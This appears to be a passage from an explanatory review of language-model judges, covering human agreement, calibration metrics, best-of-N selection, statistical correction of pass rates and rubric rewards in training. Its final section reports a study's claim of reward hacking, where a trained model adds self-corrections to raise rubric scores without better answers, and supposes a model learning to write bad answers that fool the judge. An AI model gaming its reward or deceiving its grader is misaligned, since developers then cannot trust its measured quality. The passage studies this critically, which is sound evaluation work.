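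Models made some errors because they focused on how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate new attacks on a safety system, although the rubric told graders not to. They often did this when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared one by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right.

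The human figure may also be lower than experts could achieve. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models could not search the web. More time might have helped both the researchers and the models, and it's hard to say which would have gained more.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) also found low agreement among human graders of research proposals. Three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, and they were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of pairs. Three people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would be unanimous 11% of the time. When the same students compared the model's proposals with weaker ones, they were unanimous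 on 27% to 32% of pairs.

A judge model may also accept proposals that experts would reject. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgements with experts' on whether machine-learning proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that the experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals. The model could therefore tell them apart better than its results with the standard prompt suggested, though it still made many mistakes in both directions.

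### What makes work easy or hard to grade

Agreement depends less on the subject than on whether the grader can find the answer in the text. Checking that a report gives a certain date requires little judgement, and people usually agree about it. Deciding whether a research idea is promising depends on knowledge and predictions that aren't in the proposal, so experts disagree and the judge model has no clear standard to follow. This is why results can differ so much within medicine. Checking whether an answer tells the user to call for emergency help is a much narrower task than deciding which of two answers is more helpful to a patient who can't afford treatment.

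Even simple questions are harder to answer about a long text, because the relevant evidence may be in many places. Graders agree more when one item is clearly better. The scale's range also affects agreement, but much less than the kind of work being graded.

Most of these benchmarks leave out the cases that graders would find hardest. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear winner, and the HealthBench comparison excluded cases on which the physicians were evenly split. Someone who has to grade every case should expect less agreement than the published figures, both among human graders and between them and the judge.

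## What a score or a stated confidence predicts

When a judge model gives a summary a 4 and states 80% confidence, a user may want to know whether a person would also give it a 4, and whether such verdicts are right 80% of the time. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, a judge that scores every summary one point too low gives a 4 where a person would give a 5, but its stated confidence could still closely match how often it picks the better of two summaries.

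*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared five automated judges with human raters on essays by language learners. The human raters' average, rounded to a whole level, was 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, but no automated judge gave those levels in more than 4.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the rounded human level most often, in 29.8% of cases, while the other four matched it in 13% to 15%.

Rounding explains part of the gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the study rounded them up. The study also tested the Decider, a decision model from Perplexity that returns probabilities instead of text. Its levels were on average 0.46 below the rounded labels and 0.23 below the unrounded averages. Rounding the halves down instead made the difference almost zero. Knowing how researchers calculated the human scores therefore helps when comparing them with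 a judge's scores.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To test stated confidence, researchers group verdicts by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

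Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$, $n$ is the total, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the average confidence. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

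| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 | 48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² = 10.2 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 | 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 9.6 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the Brier score is (10.2 + 9.6)/100 = 0.198.

If the judge gave the same verdicts but always stated 72% confidence, its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the wrong verdicts. Its Brier score would rise slightly, to 0.202, because that score is also lower when a judge is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones. A low ECE alone is therefore not a reason to trust a judge's confidence on individual items.

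### Picking the best of several answers

Scores can also agree with a reference on average yet be nearly useless for a particular decision. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to one question, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers of fairly similar quality, all from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without giving an explanation.

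The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

Each quality is an average over all the prompts, so random selection has a recovery of 0% and perfect selection has a recovery of 100%. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

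A made-up example with two questions and two answers to each shows how this can happen:

| Question | Answer | Reference quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 0.40 | 30 |
| Hard | D | 0.30 | 40 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.92, but on each question the judge scores the worse answer higher. The correlation is high because the judge scores answers to the easy question above answers to the hard one. That doesn't help with selection, since B and C answer different questions and the user never has to choose between them.

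In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Subtracting each prompt's average from its four scores lowered the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.47 to 0.27.

Ties made selection harder still. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference. Landesberg blames the small number of scores, but his own simulation doesn't quite support that. At the same level of noise, cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The bigger problem is probably that GPT-5 gave similar answers the same few scores. (Earlier sections described this bunching.)

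GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart when asked to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, pairwise grading cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures include 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. But where pointwise scores had tied and the reference favored one answer, the pairwise verdict still matched the reference 78.5% of the time.

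With four answers per prompt, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring each answer. With pairwise grading, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3%, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's figures are so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two tests are hardly comparable. Even so, a good result on pairs isn't enough reason to use pairwise grading for larger sets.

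Other judges did much better on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

The overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts for all five. Landesberg treats the reference scores that came with the data as stand-ins for true quality, so some apparent errors may be errors in those scores. But recovery was also low, at about 30%, on 512 maths problems whose answers are either right or wrong.

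These figures also depend on which answers the judge scores. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the four similar answers. A team that plans to choose among similar answers should test its judge on such answers.

### Two studies of calibration

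Landesberg also tested whether a judge's confidence was accurate on 490 pairs. One method asked the judge for the probability that answer A was better than B. The other used the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" when the judge gave its verdict. The table shows how often A actually won:

| Range of probability for A | Average stated probability | A won | Average token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
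| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. This average gives all five ranges equal weight, unlike the ECE defined above. Most token probabilities were in the first and last ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably make their error larger. Landesberg's explanation is that a judge restricted to "A" or "B" gives one letter a very high probability, even when that choice is wrong.

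Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, report much better calibration. Eight judges each compared about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models on Chatbot Arena. They scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the differences. They then converted the average difference $s$ into a probability that people would prefer answer A:

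$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability rises with the difference. Kargi and Salinas fitted it to human votes separately for each judge. For Qwen3-32B it was 0.50, so a lead of two points gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Without the fit ($\beta$ = 1), the same lead would give 0.88.

After fitting, the ECE was between 0.027 and 0.058 for seven of the eight judges. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, had an ECE of 0.102, and its verdicts matched people's about ten percentage points less often than its probabilities implied.

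The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3-32B's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03 after the fit, so much of its good calibration came from the human votes. Landesberg tested uncorrected probabilities. Kargi and Salinas also left out ties and took their confidence from score differences on six criteria, which vary more gradually than the probability of a single letter. Their ECE weights each group by size, unlike Landesberg's average. Different judges and data may explain some of the remaining difference.

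In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.056 to 0.096 on yes/no criteria without any fitting. Perplexity's Decider had an ECE of 0.084 on chemistry answers but 0.148 on HealthBench, where it was overconfident in both its "yes" and "no" verdicts.

### From comparisons to calibrated ratings

Kargi and Salinas used these probabilities to estimate a model's Elo rating, the score that ranks models on Chatbot Arena. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of about 64%. The usual method counts each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie, even if the judge only slightly preferred one answer. This method put the models in nearly the right order but overrated the strong ones and underrated the weak ones. Using the fitted probabilities instead reduced the average error from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9.

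The size of the judge's preference contributed little to this improvement. When the researchers counted every win as 75% of a win, however large the margin, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the fitted probabilities in the same test. They chose 75% after seeing the results, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from not treating each verdict as certain.

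The ratings still needed a margin of error that included the judges' mistakes. Collecting more comparisons can't provide one, because a judge that overrates a model will do so again. Kargi and Salinas used conformal prediction, which works from past errors:

1. Take models that already have human ratings, and measure how far the judge-based rating of each was from the human one.
2. Divide each error by that model's sampling error, which estimates how much its rating would vary with a different sample of comparisons.
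3. Find the multiple of the sampling error that would have covered about 90% of the models.
4. Apply that multiple to the sampling error of a new model.

The intervals had median widths of 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge, and covered 92% to 96% of the held-out models. The 90% guarantee holds only if new models resemble those used in step 1. With the same multiples, the intervals covered only 71.2% of a newer collection of models and 82.4% of those on a French-language site. Recalculating the multiples with human ratings from each new collection raised coverage to about 94%.

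### Correcting scores with a small human-graded sample

The same idea works for ordinary rubric scores. Someone with 5,000 summaries graded by a judge model can have people grade a random 200 of them and fit a map from the judge's scores to the human scores. If people give an average of 3.2 to the summaries the judge scored 4, the map replaces a 4 with 3.2. When some score levels have only a few human grades, a straight line or a curve that never falls is safer than a separate average for each level.

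Like the rescaling in an earlier section, such a map can't improve the order of the scores. Landesberg fitted maps of this kind for five judges. On average, they raised the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered recovery slightly, by 0.3 percentage points. Adding answer length to the map raised recovery by 2.6 points because it broke ties. But the corrected scores then agreed less often with the reference about which answer was better, so length was not a good tie-breaker.

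For pass/fail verdicts, the correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will pass

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

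$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 60% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of good answers is then (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.65, or 46%. Out of every 100 answers, the judge passes about 44 of the 46 good ones and 16 of the 54 bad ones.

An error of this size is realistic. In the legal part of the CalibratedRubric study described below, language models marked 55.6% to 62.9% of the criteria as passed, while people marked 47.1% as passed.

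The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If they come from $m_1$ answers that people passed and $m_0$ that people failed, and the judge graded $n$ other answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

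The next table applies this to the example, with the human grades split equally between good and bad answers:

| Judge verdicts | Human grades | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, uncorrected | none | 60% | ±3.0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 46% | ±9.3 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 46% | ±8.0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 46% | ±6.2 |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, but its interval, 57% to 63%, is far from the true value. More verdicts from the judge would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human grades. In this example, it would make sense to get more human grades for bad answers, because specificity accounts for almost two thirds of the variance.

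Another method corrects both pass rates and scores from 1 to 5. People grade a random sample, and the average difference between their grades and the judge's is added to the judge's overall average. If the judge passes 61% of the sample and people pass 47%, the difference is −14 points, so the judge's overall pass rate of 60% becomes 46%. Kargi and Salinas describe a family of "prediction-powered" methods that combine a few human labels with many automatic ones in this way.

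Landesberg used a related estimator to see how many reference labels his study needed. With all the labels, the 95% interval for recovery ran from 18.8% to 23.2%. With a quarter of them, it ran from 18.1% to 26.2%, and with a tenth, from 17.3% to 29.1%. Even a tenth of the labels was enough to show that the judge was better than chance and far from perfect.

These corrections give useless estimates when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge then barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones and the correction divides by a number near zero. They can also give impossible estimates. With a specificity of 0.70, even a set of entirely bad answers should pass 30% of the time, so an observed pass rate of 25% gives a negative estimate.

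The correction is most likely to fail when the judge's error rates change. Specificity measured on one model's answers may not hold for another model whose mistakes are more obvious. If the true specificity in the example were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the true pass rate would be 53%, and the corrected rate of 46% would be seven points too low. This matters most when comparing two systems, because a judge more lenient towards one can reverse their order. Each system then needs its own human-graded sample.

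Sometimes a judge's scores contain too little information to correct. On the French-language site, the two Qwen judges' score differences hardly predicted which answer people preferred, and Qwen3-32B reversed its preference in 46.8% of comparisons when the answers swapped positions. Fitting $\beta$ pulled almost every probability towards 50%. This reduced the average error in the ratings, but their rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.81 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Kargi and Salinas recommend choosing a different judge then.

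### Finding unreliable verdicts

A corrected pass rate doesn't show which of the passes are wrong. One way to look for them is to run several judges and send the items they disagree on to a person, but this misses errors that most of the judges make. (As an earlier section explained, judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people.)

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score called SCUR that needs no correct answers. It applies to a panel of judges that choose between two options by majority vote. A statistical model first estimates how strongly the panel prefers one option on each item, how strongly each judge follows that preference, and how changes to the prompt shift the verdicts. SCUR then combines three signals:

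- **Uncertainty** is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- **Mismatch** is high when a judge's own probability differs from the one predicted from the other judges. It also rises when the judge is unsure.
- **Sensitivity** is high when the preference depends on conditions such as the order of the answers or a stricter rubric.

Each signal becomes a percentile $z$ relative to a set of other items, and the risk score is

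$$\mathrm{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1 - z_U)(1 - z_C)(1 - z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

where $U$, $C$ and $S$ stand for uncertainty, mismatch and sensitivity. On one item, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The product in brackets is 0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246 = 0.0087, its cube root is 0.206, and the risk score is 0.794. Three of the five judges had voted for B on this item, and the right answer was A.

On another item, the vote was unanimous but wrong. Counting votes would have put this item among the safest, but its risk score was 0.967 because sensitivity was at the top of its range. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable.

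Averaged over five benchmarks, the panels were wrong on about 27% of items. They were wrong on 14.7% of the half with the lowest SCUR scores, compared with 17.4% of the half selected by the best of four simpler methods, which uses the uncertainty in the panel's average probability. The simpler method therefore provides most of the benefit without the statistical model. SCUR's advantage was clearer on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. Two of the benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are imprecise.

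A single judge can also help identify which scores to check. Landesberg asked a judge for a 95% interval around each score. The intervals were too narrow, covering the reference score only 74% of the time, but their widths were still informative. With a budget for a better grader to check a quarter of the prompts, checking those with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the possible gain over checking prompts at random. Checking those where the top two scores were closest achieved only 5%, because the top scores nearly always tied. Scoring each answer five times and measuring the spread worked about as well as asking for intervals.

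A program that finds an uncertain verdict needs a second grader that makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether language models could be that grader for Jev. It compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with the verdicts of three language models on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

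Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore saved money but added little accuracy. When the second grader was a fast, lower-priced language model, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the best possible uncertainty threshold. Some of the shared "errors" may be cases where people disagreed, but for a verdict that matters, a person is still a better second grader than another model.

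### Finding unreliable criteria

Instead of looking for bad verdicts, a project can look for criteria that produce them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this by measuring how often several judges agree on each criterion. If all the judges agree on $a$ of $n$ outputs, the criterion's "measurability" is

$$\hat q = \frac{1 + a}{2 + n}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few outputs. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine of ten outputs gets 10/12 = 0.83, and one with unanimous verdicts on seven of ten gets 8/12 = 0.67. At the study's strictest threshold, 0.80, the method keeps the first criterion and drops the second.

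On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. On financial research reports, it raised kappa from 0.851 to 0.971 while keeping 286 of 624 criteria, but a language model produced those reference labels, so the result doesn't measure agreement with people.

On the legal tasks, dropping the criteria that judges dispute makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but they cover less of what the rubric's writer wanted to assess, and the dropped criteria may be the most important ones. Measurability also poorly predicted which legal criteria the judges would apply as people do, with a correlation of only 0.127, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 against the model-written labels. Even after filtering, the judges were more lenient than people.

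The method needs at least three judges. With two, unanimity is the same as agreement between the pair, and the filter brought no additional gain on the two benchmarks where Chen and colleagues had only two judges.

A second step chooses a small set from the remaining criteria, favouring those that best separate the systems being compared. On one group of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way gave almost the same ranking of 15 systems as the full set, while random selection needed 131. Using fewer criteria makes a benchmark cheaper to run but doesn't make the ranking more valid, because the criteria are chosen to reproduce the ranking from the judges' own verdicts.

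### Rubric scores as training rewards

When a developer uses rubric scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, the graded work comes to depend on the judge, because training adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scores highly. For example, rechecking a calculation may be a good sign in ordinary answers because careful answers tend to include it. Once rechecking earns points, the model can learn to add it whether or not it helps.

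*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an existing method, Rubrics as Rewards, which combines all the verdicts on a solution into one number and applies it to the whole text. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, and had a judge check every step in 1,000 solutions the model wrote before this training. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. A single reward for the whole solution would therefore encourage many bad steps and discourage many good ones.

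The table shows how the trained models behaved on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A solution counts as looping if it keeps correcting itself or repeats its steps, headings or paragraphs.

| Model | Self-corrections per solution | Solutions that loop (%) | Accuracy when looping (%) | Accuracy otherwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.9 | 56.8 | 25.9 | 16.1 |
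| Rubrics as Rewards | 25.4 | 48.1 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
| Step-wise rewards | 14.8 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 52.8 |

Xie and colleagues interpret the rise in self-corrections as reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without improving its answers. This is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it. The untrained model looped even more often, apparently by repeating itself rather than correcting itself. The study also gives no looping figures for a model trained only on right and wrong final answers, which might have developed the same behavior. Training with rubrics also improved the answers, from 23.3% to 43.2% correct on AIME 2025 in the main test.

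In the step-wise method, the judge assigns each criterion to one step, so the reward or penalty affects only that step. A program compares each step's reward with the rewards for the same step in other attempts at the problem, then adds the result to a separate reward for a correct final answer. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 49.1%, and average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 69.0% to 72.5%. The new reward reduced looping, but looping was still common.

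The medical model in an earlier section is a clearer example of a misleading score. Its HealthBench score rose during training while the model became much worse at getting the main decision right.

A correction fitted before training can't be relied on afterwards. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 46%, but the model learns to write bad answers that look good, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The observed pass rate then rises from 60% to 71%, and the old correction estimates the true rate at 63%, which is a false gain of 17 points.

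Best-of-N selection has a milder form of the same problem, because choosing the highest of many scores favours answers the judge overrates as well as good answers. A developer who trains on a rubric score therefore needs human grades for the trained model's own answers, collected again as training goes on, and some criteria that are never used in the reward.
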